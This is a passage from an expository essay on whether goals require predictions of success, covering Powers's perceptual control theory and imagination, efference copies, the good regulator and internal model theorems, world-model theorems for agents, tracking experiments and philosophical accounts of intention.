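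A goal can therefore have the same content as a past perception. However, a single signal in this theory carries only a magnitude. A reference of 60 is about the height of a hand because the loop senses that height, just as a thermostat's setting is about temperature because the thermostat senses temperature. A picture of a hand on a mirror takes many signals at once, such as those for position, touch and the bend of the fingers. Richards and von Glasersfeld (1979), in *The Control of Perception and the Construction of Reality*, accordingly describe Powers's goals as specific values of sensory signals, or constellations of them.

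Powers, Clark and McFarland admitted that it was a mystery how the brain makes these recordings, though they thought that experiments with electrical stimulation of the brain supported the idea. Their account is best read as a design that would work, not as a finding about neurons. It is attractive because the brain needs no separate code for goals if it can reuse the signals it already has for perceptions.

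### The same signal in two places

The design so far can reproduce a past experience but can't remember one, because a person perceives only perceptual signals and the replayed signal goes to a comparator instead. To let the system remember and imagine, the 1960 theory adds a second connection from the memory into the perceptual pathway.

The connection that replays a memory must join the perceptual pathway after the loop's input function, because the recorded signal has already passed through that function. Suppose the function squares its input, so that an input of 3 produces a perceptual signal of 9, which the loop records. Replaying the recording through the same function would turn the 9 into 81. The replayed signal must instead enter at the next level up, where the higher loop receives it like any other signal from below.

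In the 1960 version, this connection branches off from the reference signal, which still reaches the lower comparator. The lower loop would still act on that signal, so imagining a movement would tend to produce it, much as James thought. But people can usually imagine standing up without doing it. The 1973 chapter distinguishes four modes, which two switches are enough to produce. One switch sends the replayed signal either to the lower comparator or along a side line. The other connects the higher loop either to the lower loop's present perceptual signal or to the side line.

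| Mode | Where the replayed signal goes | What the higher loop receives |
|---|---|---|
| Control | lower comparator | present perception |
| Passive observation | nowhere | present perception |
| Automatic | lower comparator | nothing |
| Imagination | higher loop | the replayed signal |

In control mode, the driver reaches for the mirror and feels her hand approach it. In passive observation, she notices where her hand is without trying to put it anywhere. In automatic mode, her foot holds the accelerator at the right pressure while the higher loop receives no signal about it.

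In imagination mode, she pictures reaching for the mirror. The height reference again starts at 30 cm, with her actual hand at 23 cm. The higher loop receives the replayed 30 cm as if it were the height of her hand, so the imagined gap is 20 cm. The loop adds 20 cm to the reference and the memory replays 50 cm, which brings the loop's error to zero in one step while her hand stays at 23 cm.

In control mode, the higher loop's perceptual signal depends on how well the lower loop performs. In imagination mode, it depends only on the reference signal that the higher loop sends to the lower one, so the error disappears and every goal set for the lower loop seems to be met immediately. The imagined hand would reach the mirror just as easily if the mirror were three metres away. If imagined success removes error, it might also remove effort, and psychologists have looked for this effect in people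 who fantasise about getting what they want.

The example also shows that the driver can imagine the right perception in this way without learning what it takes to get it. The imagined reach ended with a height reference of 50 cm. If she switches to control mode with that reference, the weight of her arm stops her hand at 41 cm, and the higher loop still has to raise the reference to 60 cm.

The switches don't explain how the driver keeps still, either. Powers notes that a loop without a reference signal behaves as though its reference were zero. Cutting off the height reference would therefore send the hand to 4 cm below the steering wheel while the driver imagined touching the mirror. For a loop that controls muscle effort, zero means going limp. That is fine for someone daydreaming in an armchair, but someone on a ladder could fall, so something else has to hold the lower loops steady.

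### What makes one a goal and the other an image

A goal and an imagined perception can have exactly the same content, and can even come from the same recording in the same memory, but the signal has a different effect in each case. As a goal, it goes to the comparator of the lower loop, which subtracts its present perception from the signal and acts on any difference. As an imagined perception, it enters the perceptual pathway, where the higher loop treats it as a perception of the present and stops acting if it matches that loop's own reference.

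So a person can have a goal without imagining it, as when the driver's foot holds the accelerator steady while she thinks about something else, and can imagine something without having it as a goal. The replayed signal comes from the past, and neither pathway includes a prediction that the event will happen again.

However, the imagined signal does stand in for a belief about the present, which raises the question of how the driver knows she is only imagining. Powers, Clark and McFarland attribute planning, dreaming and hallucination to the same connection, and no signal in the model marks a perception as imagined. Richards and von Glasersfeld conclude that an organism has access only to its own signals and so can never compare them with the outside world. Vidal said much the same about the thermostat. But real perceptions are harder to change, because the hand is heavy and the bag makes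 it heavier, while perceptions in imagination mode immediately match what the higher loop specifies. A person could learn to use this difference as a clue, since it appears in her own signals.

The test isn't reliable, because imagination and perception can mix. The 1960 papers suggest that the brain can adjust the mixture, from all imagination in sleep to almost none in danger, and that in ordinary life a little imagination fills in small discrepancies. If the higher loop receives a blend of nine parts present height and one part replayed height, it detects no gap when the hand is about 1 cm short of the mirror. With an even blend, the hand stops nearly 5 cm short. According to the papers, a little imagination would help by sparing people from struggling over trivial errors, but it helps only as long as the errors really are trivial.

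### Goals that memory doesn't supply

People pursue things they have never perceived. A cook, for example, can aim for a dish that nobody has made. The theory allows for this by letting the higher loop replay several recordings of past perceptions together in a new combination.

Other cases fit less well. Several higher loops may set references for the same lower loops. Powers describes an arrangement in which one higher loop controls the sum of two quantities and another controls their difference. On a stereo, for example, one loop might have a goal of 10 for the total volume, while the other has a goal of keeping the left speaker louder than the right by 2. The left speaker ends up at 6 and the right at 4. Neither higher loop had 6 or 4 as its goal, and those values needn't match any recorded perception.

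The most telling case is a pianist playing a fast run, where the notes come faster than the loops for finger position can follow. Powers suggests that the higher loop exaggerates each reference, so that the error is large enough to move the fingers in time, and then switches to the next reference long before the fingers reach the first one. He adds that reaching the exaggerated positions might break a finger. If he is right, these references can't be replays of past perceptions, because the pianist's fingers have never been in those positions. They also can't be forecasts, because the technique works only if the fingers never reach them.

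Some goals are limits rather than levels to match. If a driver wants to stay under 100 km/h, a loop with an ordinary reference of 100 would wrongly make her speed up when she is doing 90. Her comparator has to respond only when the perception is above the reference. This is a small change, and perhaps even the natural arrangement for a comparator made of nerve cells, since a cell's firing rate can't be negative.

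A goal such as getting fitter specifies a direction. Powers's hierarchy includes loops that control rates of change, and he says the reference for such a loop sets how fast something changes, but not where the change starts or ends. Getting fitter can then be a reference for a positive rate of change in fitness. Getting as fit as possible is harder to express as a reference, because no value counts as success. One could set the reference out of reach, as the pianist does, and accept a permanent error.

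Avoidance is a particular problem for the memory account. Someone once bitten by a snake has a vivid recording of the bite, but replaying that recording as a reference would make her try to get bitten again. She needs a loop that senses how much the present situation resembles the bite and has a reference of zero. The memory then helps determine what the loop senses but supplies no part of the reference.

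The highest loops have no loops above them to set their references. The 1960 papers attribute these references to noise, or to a separate system that builds the hierarchy. This system monitors bodily variables, such as those behind hunger. When they stray from their references, it changes connections in the brain at random, and does so faster when the error is larger. A new arrangement lasts if it reduces the error. This suggests how the frog under the jar could find its way out, by trying changes until one helps.

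The references of this system have to come from the genes, because it must work before the animal has learned anything. So even on Powers's account, an organism's most basic goals aren't memories. He later wrote that his answer to the question of where an adult's highest goals come from was "essentially to ignore it". He thought they might be built in, or come from memory or somewhere else. He was open about this gap, but it is a large one for a theory of purpose, because people would give these goals as their reasons for everything else they do.

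### Reference signals and efference copies

Psychologists have sometimes confused the reference signal with an efference copy, which is a copy of a command the brain sends to the muscles. In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the brain uses such copies to cancel the sensations an animal causes by moving. When a fly turns, for example, the scene sweeps across its eyes as if the surroundings had turned the other way. Flies reflexively turn to follow moving surroundings, so the reflex should undo every turn the fly makes. On von Holst's account, the efference copy prevents this by subtracting the part of the visual signal caused by the fly's own movement.

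Hershberger (1998), in *Control Systems With A Priori Intentions Register Environmental Disturbances A Posteriori*, distinguishes reference signals from efference copies. A reference signal is a copy of the intended input and exists before the system achieves that input, whereas an efference copy is a copy of the output and exists only after the system has produced the command. When a driver sets the cruise control, the reference is the speed she wants. The engine's torque then rises and falls with the slope of the road, so someone could work out where the hills were from a record of the torque but not from the set speed.

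The same thing happens when eyes follow an aircraft. The eyes control the position of its image, keeping it nearly still at the centre of the retina, so the information about where the aircraft is going is in the commands to the eye muscles, with little of it on the retina.

Hershberger goes further and calls von Holst's hypothesis fatally flawed, because a good control loop already keeps outside influences out of the perception it controls, so it doesn't need to subtract anything. Mittelstaedt had found that a fly with its head fixed upside down circles endlessly once it starts to turn, and von Holst took this as evidence for the efference copy. Hershberger replies that turning the head over reverses the feedback, so each correction makes the error worse, as in a thermostat with its wires crossed.

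That explains the fly, but his broader argument covers only the perception under control. While the eyes follow the aircraft, the image of the clouds behind it sweeps across the retina. To judge whether the clouds are moving, the brain still has to allow for the eyes' movement, and a copy of the command would help. Hershberger accepts that such copies tell people where they are looking.

The contrast between efference copies and reference signals helps clarify the nature of goals. A system can use an efference copy of its own command to predict what it will sense, provided it has learned how the body usually responds. A reference signal doesn't require that knowledge.

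### Thinking as controlled imagination

Powers applied the imagination mode to planning and to chess. It suits chess in one respect, because a player who decides to move her bishop can count on the bishop reaching its square. But the position she cares about also depends on her opponent's reply, and she can't get that reply by replaying her own reference signals. Dreams are also a problem, because people dream of failing at things, such as catching a train, which shouldn't happen if every goal in imagination succeeds at once.

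Giovanni Pezzulo and Cristiano Castelfranchi offered a richer version in *Thinking as the Control of Imagination* (2009). In their account, agents first develop internal models that predict the results of their actions, because these models help guide action. Agents can then run the models without acting, and thinking consists of controlling these simulations rather than controlling behaviour and perception directly. The imagined result now comes from a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to an action, so it can differ from what the agent wants.

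Theorists working on Powers's theory, now known as perceptual control theory, have continued to write about imagination. The collection *Living in the Loop* (2023) opens with perceptual levels, consciousness and imagination. Taylor's *Powers of Perceptual Control* covers planning and world models in the same chapter as the imagination loop.

If the driver has a world model that contains the formula for her arm, she can imagine the reach again. She tries a height reference of 50 cm, and the model predicts a hand height of 41 cm, which is 9 cm short. She raises the imagined reference, and the simulation settles at 60 cm, the reference that would actually work. If her arm reaches only 45 cm above the wheel and the model includes that limit, the simulated hand stops 5 cm short however high she sets the reference. Like the thermostat that could calculate its own failure, she keeps her goal despite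 an accurate forecast that she will miss it. The remaining gap gives her a reason to imagine trying something else, such as undoing her seat belt and leaning forward.

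## Whether control requires prediction: theorems and experiments

A driver reaching for the mirror can use a model of her arm to work out in imagination how high to set her reference, or she can reach without a model and let feedback correct the error. Several theorems seem to rule out the second method, because they conclude that anything that controls well must contain a model of what it controls. If they are right, it matters what the model represents, because a controller might need to model the weather or its own heater without needing to believe that it will succeed.

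### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that making a model is necessary for good regulation, not merely optional. They hoped neurophysiologists could learn from the result what a brain has to do.

In their set-up, an event $s$ in the system and an action $r$ by the regulator jointly determine an outcome $z$. The events have fixed probabilities, and a regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in response to each event. A regulator succeeds to the extent that it makes the entropy of the outcomes small:

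$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k)$$

Entropy measures how scattered the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best regulator sometimes responds to the same event with two different actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't the best after all. All the actions the best regulator takes in response to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome. This leaves a mapping that assigns one action to each event, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

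In the heated room, the events might be outdoor temperatures of 10 °C, 0 °C and −5 °C. A regulator that reads an outdoor thermometer and sets the heater to 1 kW, 2 kW and 2.5 kW respectively keeps the room at 20 °C. Its three-line table is a model in the sense of the theorem, though it can't be used to predict the weather or what would happen at any other heater power.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the mapping could assign the same action to every event. Someone who wants the bath to end up empty can leave the plug out whatever the water level, and it always will. It would be odd to say that she has therefore modelled the bath. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that, despite its title, the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby admit this themselves.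 Some regulators do equally well without being models, but the theorem excludes them as needlessly complex.

The theorem is even less relevant to belief in success, because its measure of success leaves out the goal. A regulator that always holds the room at 10 °C produces zero entropy in the outcome, and so does one that always holds it at 20 °C. Conant and Ashby start with a set of good outcomes but replace it with entropy before the proof.

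They also thought feedback was a primitive way to regulate, because the regulator can respond only after an error has occurred. When a cow's blood cools, its brain raises heat production. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain goes up without first going down, because the skin senses the cold and the nervous system reacts before the blood has cooled.

The cow seems to anticipate something here, if only because cold skin usually leads to cold blood. This method's weakness is that it depends on calibration. Suppose a draughty door raises the room's heat loss from 0.1 to 0.11 kW per degree. On a 0 °C day the three-line table still gives 2 kW, so the room settles at about 18.2 °C, and nothing corrects the error. A controller with integral action increases the power to 2.2 kW and brings the room back to 20 °C without any information about the door.

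### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that a linear regulator must use feedback from the variable it regulates if it is to keep regulating perfectly when the system's parameters change slightly. The feedback loop must also contain a model of the "dynamic structure" of the disturbances and reference signals it has to handle. If there are several regulated variables, the loop needs a copy of the model for each.

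When regulation is perfect, the error is zero, so a controller that responds only to error has no input. But the disturbance continues, so the controller must be able to keep producing the exact cancelling action by itself.

If the disturbance is constant, the controller needs a part whose output stays constant when its input is zero. An integrator, such as the integral term in the heated room, does this, and it is the simplest internal model. With no error, it obeys the same equation as a constant disturbance,

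$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0$$

A single integrator can't hold the room at its target temperature while the weather keeps getting colder. Suppose the outdoor temperature falls by 1 °C an hour, so the heater's power has to rise by 0.1 kW every hour. If the integral term adds 0.5 kW per hour for each degree of error, the room has to stay 0.2 °C too cold to keep the power rising at that rate. A second integrator, feeding the first, would keep the power rising at zero error. To cancel a smooth daily temperature cycle, the controller would need an oscillator with a period of 24 hours.

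These models are part of the controller in a straightforward sense. An engineer can point to the integrator, and removing it brings back the leftover error. But the integrator models only how disturbances change, not what causes them. An integrator holding 2 kW might be compensating for a 0 °C day, or for a 10 °C day with twice the heat loss.

The oscillator comes closer to a forecast, since it runs through tomorrow's cycle whether or not an error prompts it, but that cycle represents the weather. The theorem assumes that the controller succeeds, but the controller doesn't have to contain that assumption. When the window is open and the room is ten degrees too cold, the integrator still embodies the rule that disturbances are constant, and that rule is correct.

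The theorem also applies only to perfect regulation. The proportional controller has no internal model of a constant disturbance, but it still keeps the room's temperature within a degree of the reference.

### Whose model is it?

Wonham later worked on abstract versions of the principle that don't depend on linear equations. An explanatory post on the Alignment Forum, *The internal model principle*, asks whether one of these versions counts as a selection theorem, a result about the structure that successful systems must have. The answer depends on whether the model is really inside the system.

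Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, reconstruct Hepburn and Wonham's version of the principle. That version describes a system made up of an environment that nothing else influences, a plant (the thing under control) and a controller. Wherever the system starts, it must eventually enter a set of target states and stay there. From then on the controller must run open loop, so that its next state depends only on its present state, not on what it senses. Hepburn and Wonham further assume that each state of the settled environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system.

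Baltieri and colleagues find the one-to-one assumption hard to motivate. They drop it and get a model of the whole settled system rather than of the environment alone. They also think the open-loop assumption is strong. A controller that keeps a noisy quantity within a margin can't ignore its sensors, because it has to keep reacting to the noise.

A model, in their definition, is a mapping $\mu$ from the states of a larger system to the states of a smaller one that respects how both change. For systems without inputs, if $f$ moves the larger system forward one step and $g$ does the same for the smaller one, then

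$$\mu(f(x)) = g(\mu(x))$$

A central-heating timer runs through off, on, off and on as the day runs through night, morning, afternoon and evening. Someone who knows this schedule can infer from the timer's being on that it is morning or evening. Baltieri and colleagues treat this set of possibilities as the timer's belief. They prove that such beliefs change as a consistent Bayesian reasoner's would, in a version of Bayesian reasoning that tracks what is possible but not how probable it is. This reasoning is very limited, since the beliefs never depend on an observation. The mapping from timer states to times of day also exists only in a designer's or theorist's description of the timer and the day together, not in the timer itself.

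In the reading that covers the whole system, the attributed beliefs imply success, because the theorem covers only states reached after the system has settled among its targets. Such beliefs are not attributed to a controller that is still moving toward its targets.

The same four researchers, in the good regulator theorem of Virgo and colleagues, manage without most of these assumptions. Their agent can have incomplete information and can react to its sensors at every step. An observer picks a "good set" of combined states of agent and environment, which define what the agent is supposed to achieve. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some non-empty set $R$ that the combined system never leaves once it is in it. When the agent is in state $x$, the observer credits it with believing that the environment is in one of the states that go with $x$ in $R$:

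$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}$$

According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met.

A simple thermostat shows how this works. Suppose the room gains one degree per step with the heater on and loses one with it off, and the good set is 19 to 21 °C. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 °C or below, switches it off at 21 °C or above, and leaves it as it was at 20 °C. The temperature then runs 19, 20, 21, 20, 19 and so on. When the heater is on, the room is at 19 or 20 °C, so the observer attributes that belief to the thermostat. When the heater is off, the attributed belief is 20 or 21 °C. A thermostat that believes the room is at 19 or 20 °C and heats it should expect 20 or 21 °C next. If the reading is 21 °C, the thermostat moves to the state whose attributed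 belief includes 21 °C.

This theorem does attribute a belief in success, and even a belief that success will last. But these beliefs come from the observer's choice of $R$ inside the good set. The lemma behind the theorem needs only a set of states that the system never leaves, and such a set can lie outside the good one. Suppose someone opens the window and the room stays at 10 °C with the heater on. That combination repeats forever, so an observer can consistently say that the thermostat believes the room is at 10 °C, while its goal is still 19 to 21 °C. The thermostat's belief is then true even though it no longer counts as a good regulator.

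Virgo and colleagues accept that some of the models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the theorem lets an observer credit it with a single, unchanging belief about the door. They contrast it with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change as she finds clues and reflect what she knows about the case. They reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer must begin by building a model because of the doorstop example.

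### Finding out what a system controls

On this account the observer also chooses the good set, so another observer might attribute a different goal to the same system. Experiments can rule out many of these choices, which makes the attribution less arbitrary than it sounds.

Powers's test for the controlled variable begins with a guess about what an organism is controlling. The experimenter works out how far a disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it, then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves that far, the guess was wrong. If it hardly moves, the experimenter still has to check that the organism's actions are cancelling the disturbance, since a table bolted to the floor also hardly moves when pushed. The last step is to block the sense the organism uses to perceive the variable and see whether control fails.

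A well-known demonstration uses two rubber bands knotted together. The experimenter pulls one end, and the participant holds the other and tries to keep the knot over a dot. If the bands are equally stretchy, the knot lies about halfway between the two hands, so when the experimenter moves 10 cm to the left, the participant has to move 10 cm to the right. When the experimenter traces a shape, the participant's hand traces the same shape rotated by 180 degrees.

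Observers find it hard to see what the participant is doing. *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) reports three studies in which people had to identify the intention of someone controlling the knot, and most got it wrong. The knot stays still and is easy to overlook next to the conspicuous movements of the hand.

A computer task can make the mismatch more striking. A program pushes a cursor along the path of an upside-down "hello" while a participant tries to hold the cursor still. If she succeeds, her hand writes "hello" the right way up, although her only goal is to keep the cursor still. An observer can test whether she intends to write by stopping the disturbance halfway through. She would finish the word if she were trying to write it, but would stop if she were only controlling the cursor. The task is also hard to explain with a simple ideomotor theory, because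 she needn't have any image of the movement her hand makes.

Tracking tasks of this kind allow precise comparisons with models. In a simple one, the position of the hand, $u$, changes at a rate proportional to the error, and the cursor's position is the sum of the hand and the disturbance:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = G(r-p), \qquad p = u + d$$

Suppose $G$ is 5 per second, the reference is a fixed point, and the disturbance swings smoothly back and forth about every 12.6 seconds. The cursor then moves only a tenth as far as the disturbance alone would push it. The correlations are as follows.

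| Signals compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hand and disturbance | −0.995 |
| Cursor and disturbance | 0.10 |
| Cursor and hand | 0 |

Marken looks for these two marks of control, a variable that hardly responds to the disturbance and an action that mirrors the disturbance. In this model, only the error in the cursor's position moves the hand, yet the positions of the cursor and the hand have zero correlation because the hand's position depends on the accumulated error. A psychologist looking for a stimulus that drives the response would therefore dismiss the cursor.

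Researchers fit such models by adjusting $G$ until the model's hand movements match a participant's as closely as possible. But anyone who keeps the cursor still must move her hand opposite to the disturbance, whether she uses feedback, prediction or both. A correlation of 0.99 between her hand movements and the model's therefore mostly shows that both control the cursor. To find out how she controls it, researchers have to look at the small errors that remain.

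Regular disturbances help test whether people use prediction. In the model above, the lag at a given frequency is the same whether or not the movement is predictable, but people generally follow a repeating pattern with less lag than an irregular one. This suggests that they learn the pattern. According to the internal model principle, they would need something in the control loop that can reproduce it.

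Expectation seems to matter less in fast reactions. In *Perceiving instability*, Parr, Mills and colleagues (2026) disturbed participants' balance, sometimes in ways that violated the participants' expectations. The early neural and motor responses depended mainly on sensory input, and the researchers found no sign that these responses encoded a mismatch between what was expected and what happened. Expectations did appear to affect how unstable the participants felt. The paper is a preprint, but if its findings hold up, the fastest balance corrections don't rely on those expectations.

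### Catching a ball and governing an engine

Marken's fielder model, described earlier, controls features of the ball's image rather than predicting where the ball will land, although a fielder running to catch a ball looks like someone who has made that prediction. The geometry is simple when the ball comes straight towards the fielder and air resistance is negligible.

Suppose the ball leaves the bat at ground level, travels forward at 15 m/s and stays in the air for 3 seconds, so it lands 45 m away. With gravity rounded to 10 m/s², the ball is 10 m high after one second and again after two. The tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from her.

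| Fielder's distance from the bat | Tangent after 1 s | Tangent after 2 s | Its rise is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 m (too far back) | 0.25 | 0.40 | slowing |
| 45 m (landing point) | 0.33 | 0.67 | steady |
| 40 m (too far forward) | 0.40 | 1.00 | quickening |

Seen from the landing point, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises at a steady 1/3 per second throughout the flight. So the fielder can run forward when the rise slows and back when it quickens, and if she is fast enough, she will reach the landing point in time. Her reference is a steady rise in the present, though an onlooker who knows the geometry could use it to predict the catch.

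If the ball is out of her reach, the tangent keeps accelerating and she keeps running back. The method fails when she loses sight of the ball. A fielder who turns her back, sprints to a spot and looks up again must be relying on something besides what she currently sees.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins two heavy balls on hinged arms. When it speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. In the 1990s Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of regulation without representation. He contrasted it with an imaginary computerised governor that would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed and calculate a correction. William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms does represent the speed, because the linkage uses the angle to adjust the valve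 according to the speed.

Bechtel seems to be right if a perceptual signal counts as a representation, since the arm angle varies with the engine's speed and controls the valve. But a representation of the current speed isn't a prediction. The governor also has no separate component for its reference, which depends on the length of the arms and how the linkage connects them to the valve. The governor worked well enough for industry, but a heavier load makes the engine settle at a slightly lower speed, as one would expect from the internal model principle, since a simple governor contains no integrator.

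### A delay of a fifth of a second

Nerves and muscles take time to act, so feedback always arrives late. Suppose someone tracks a target moving at 1 m/s by always putting her hand where she sees it. If what she sees is 0.2 seconds old, her hand is 0.2 m behind the target.

She can remove the lag by adding 0.2 times the perceived velocity to the perceived position:

$$\hat{x}(t) = x(t-0.2) + 0.2\,v(t-0.2)$$

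With $v$ at 1 m/s, the correction is 0.2 m, and her hand is on the target. If the target is speeding up by 2 m/s every second, the corrected hand is still 0.04 m behind, because the formula leaves out acceleration. If the target suddenly reverses, her hand keeps moving in the old direction for the next 0.2 seconds and ends up 0.4 m from the target. Without the correction, it would never have been more than 0.2 m away.

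Whether this counts as prediction depends on what the word means. The corrected position is a prediction in the sense that it goes beyond what she has sensed and can be wrong, as the reversal shows, though it is about where the target is now. But the same circuit is also an ordinary controller that perceives a weighted sum of position and velocity, and nothing in it has to represent the delay. The weight of 0.2 could come from trial and error, if the person (or evolution) kept changing it until the lag disappeared.

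A second integrator can also remove the lag, without the velocity term. If she sees both her hand and the target 0.2 seconds late, and her movement depends on the error she sees between them, a stable loop with a second integrator will bring that error to zero when the target moves at any steady speed. Like the heater's integrator, this loop contains no forecast.

We could more naturally call the extrapolated position a forecast if she also used it for other purposes, such as warning someone in the target's path, and revised how she computed it when it turned out wrong. Even then, the forecast would be about the target, not about whether she would keep up with it.

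### Longer delays and plans

Adding a bit of velocity won't help much with a shower whose water takes 20 seconds to come through the pipe. If someone turns the tap at a speed proportional to how cold the water feels, the delay limits how strongly she can respond. For a loop that integrates the error, with gain $G$ and delay $\tau$, the swings in temperature grow without limit once

$$G\tau > \frac{\pi}{2}$$

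With a delay of 0.2 seconds, $G$ can be as high as about 7.9 per second. With a delay of 20 seconds, the limit is a hundred times lower, so she must turn the tap very slowly or the water will alternate between scalding and freezing. She would do better to keep track of the turns she has already made, predict the temperature they will bring, and correct only the error that would be left. For that she needs a model of the tap and the pipe.

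Perceptual control theorists can rightly reply that feedback still has to correct the model's mistakes, since the water pressure changes when someone else in the house runs a bath. But in saying so they accept that the model is useful.

The case for models is stronger for planning, and Richens and colleagues formalized it in a theorem about agents that can pursue many goals. Their environment has finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

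From such an agent's choices alone, an outsider can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities. Imagine a robot with a lock that opens 70 percent of the time. The outsider gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: press a red button and then have the lock open at most $k$ times in 100 tries, or press a blue button and then have it open more than $k$ times. A perfect robot presses the button for the likelier result. For small $k$ it presses blue, and it switches to red when $k$ reaches 70, which reveals the probability of 0.7. In general, the error in an estimate of a probability $P$ is at most

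$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

At a depth of 201, that gives 0.046 for the lock if the agent is perfect and 0.065 if it is only guaranteed to do half as well as possible.

The researchers also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The reconstructed model was still fairly accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

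*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and to agents that choose at random. For random agents, $\delta$ has to be less than one half, because a robot that tosses a coin to choose a button gets the right result half the time without knowing anything about the lock. That makes it at least half as good as the best possible robot.

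Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the next state needs no such model. An outsider can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, even if it always chooses optimally. So the fielder and the governor are consistent with the theorem, because neither has to handle long sequences of unfamiliar goals.

The case for attributing the model to the agent is stronger here than in the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, because the agent's policy contains enough information to recover the true probabilities, while a doorstop's doesn't. But Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses this information to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

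The theorem doesn't require the agent to believe that it will succeed, because it defines competence relative to the best possible agent. If no robot could repair a certain machine more than 5 percent of the time, a robot that manages 5 percent is as competent as it can be, and an accurate world model would predict a 95 percent chance of failure. The proof also depends on keeping the goal separate from the model. It gives the agent one goal after another in an environment whose probabilities stay the same, and the agent's choices reveal those probabilities.

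## Whether intending requires believing in success: philosophy and agent logics

A robot that expects to fail 95 percent of the time can still be as competent as possible at repairing a machine. Many philosophers would doubt that it could intend to repair the machine, because they hold that anyone who intends to do something believes she will do it. The lecture notes *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* call this the intention-belief principle.

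Intending is narrower than wanting. Someone may want both to spend Friday in Leeds and to spend it at home, but once she intends to go to Leeds, she has settled the matter and can start planning the details. A thermostat never settles such a question, so it isn't a counterexample to the principle.

### Why intention seems to involve belief

Paul Grice pointed out in 1971 that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". "I intend to, but I won't" sounds worse, while "I want to, but I won't" is an everyday remark. English speakers also use the same words for intentions and predictions, as in "I'm going to be a dentist" and "I'm going to be late". Both facts are easy to explain if intending to do something includes believing that one will do it.

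Saying "I'm going to collect you at six, but I might not" sounds odd, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such oddness might have explanations other than a belief in success. The first half invites the listener to rely on the speaker and the second half takes the invitation back, which would sound odd even if the speaker's intention contained no belief. People also say "I'll probably go to the shop". *Uncertainty and Intention* (Lennertz, 2023) uses remarks of this kind to argue that at least one of two popular theses is false: that intending to do something implies believing one will do it, and that it commits one to doing it.

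A better argument for the intention-belief principle comes from planning. Someone who intends to be in Leeds on Friday can arrange to have dinner there and turn down an invitation in Bristol. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Michael Bratman treats intentions as partial plans that people fill in as the time approaches. Such plans let people decide in advance and coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. Bratman argues that plans do this best when they are consistent with the planner's beliefs. A defender of the principle goes further and says that the planner must believe the plan will succeed, because it seems pointless for someone to book a table in Leeds without believing they will be there.

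The principle might also explain why people who intend an end should intend the means. Suppose someone intends to fly on Friday, and so believes that she will, and also believes that she can't fly without renewing her passport. If she doesn't believe that she will renew it, her beliefs are incoherent. However, she could make them coherent just by coming to believe that she will renew it, without intending to. Defenders of the principle still have to explain why she should also form the intention.

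They also have to explain what else an intention involves, since people believe many things about their own futures that they don't intend. In 1989 David Velleman proposed that an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation. A desire for its fulfilment motivates it, and it represents itself as self-fulfilling and motivated in this way. On this view, someone who intends to walk to the shop expects to walk there and has a general desire to know what she is doing. The expectation is her goal, and she walks because walking would make it correct and so give her that knowledge.

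Bratman objected that this mechanism applies too widely. Someone nervous about giving a speech may expect to mispronounce a word. If a desire for self-knowledge pushes people to do what they expect to do, it should push her to mispronounce the word just as strongly as it pushes her to walk to the shop. Gilbert Harman's later account avoids this by counting a belief as an intention only if it can guide and motivate action through practical thought. But then the belief plays the role that desire plays in other theories, and the fact that it is a belief explains less.

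Grice had a different worry, about evidence. If deciding to do something were a way of coming to believe that one will do it, he wrote, decision would be "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Harman and Velleman reply that the decision itself provides the evidence. Someone who has decided to go to Leeds, and knows that she usually carries out her decisions, has good reason to believe that she will go. Critics answer that this would also let her believe she will leap across a chasm, even without evidence that she can jump that far, provided she knew that believing it would make her succeed.

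In Grice's account, a person first makes up her mind, and then infers from this, and from what she knows of her abilities, that she will do what she decided. Grice still held that intending requires this belief, but the state of will she infers it from includes no belief. That state resembles a reference signal, and the inference resembles a forecast that takes the reference signal into account, though the forecast may be unfavourable.

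### The carbon copier

Donald Davidson imagined a man who puts carbon paper between sheets and presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten legible copies at once. The man doubts that the bottom sheets are legible, so he doesn't believe that he is making ten copies. But if he is making ten, he seems to be doing it intentionally.

Davidson didn't give up every belief condition. He still held that nobody can intend what she believes to be impossible.

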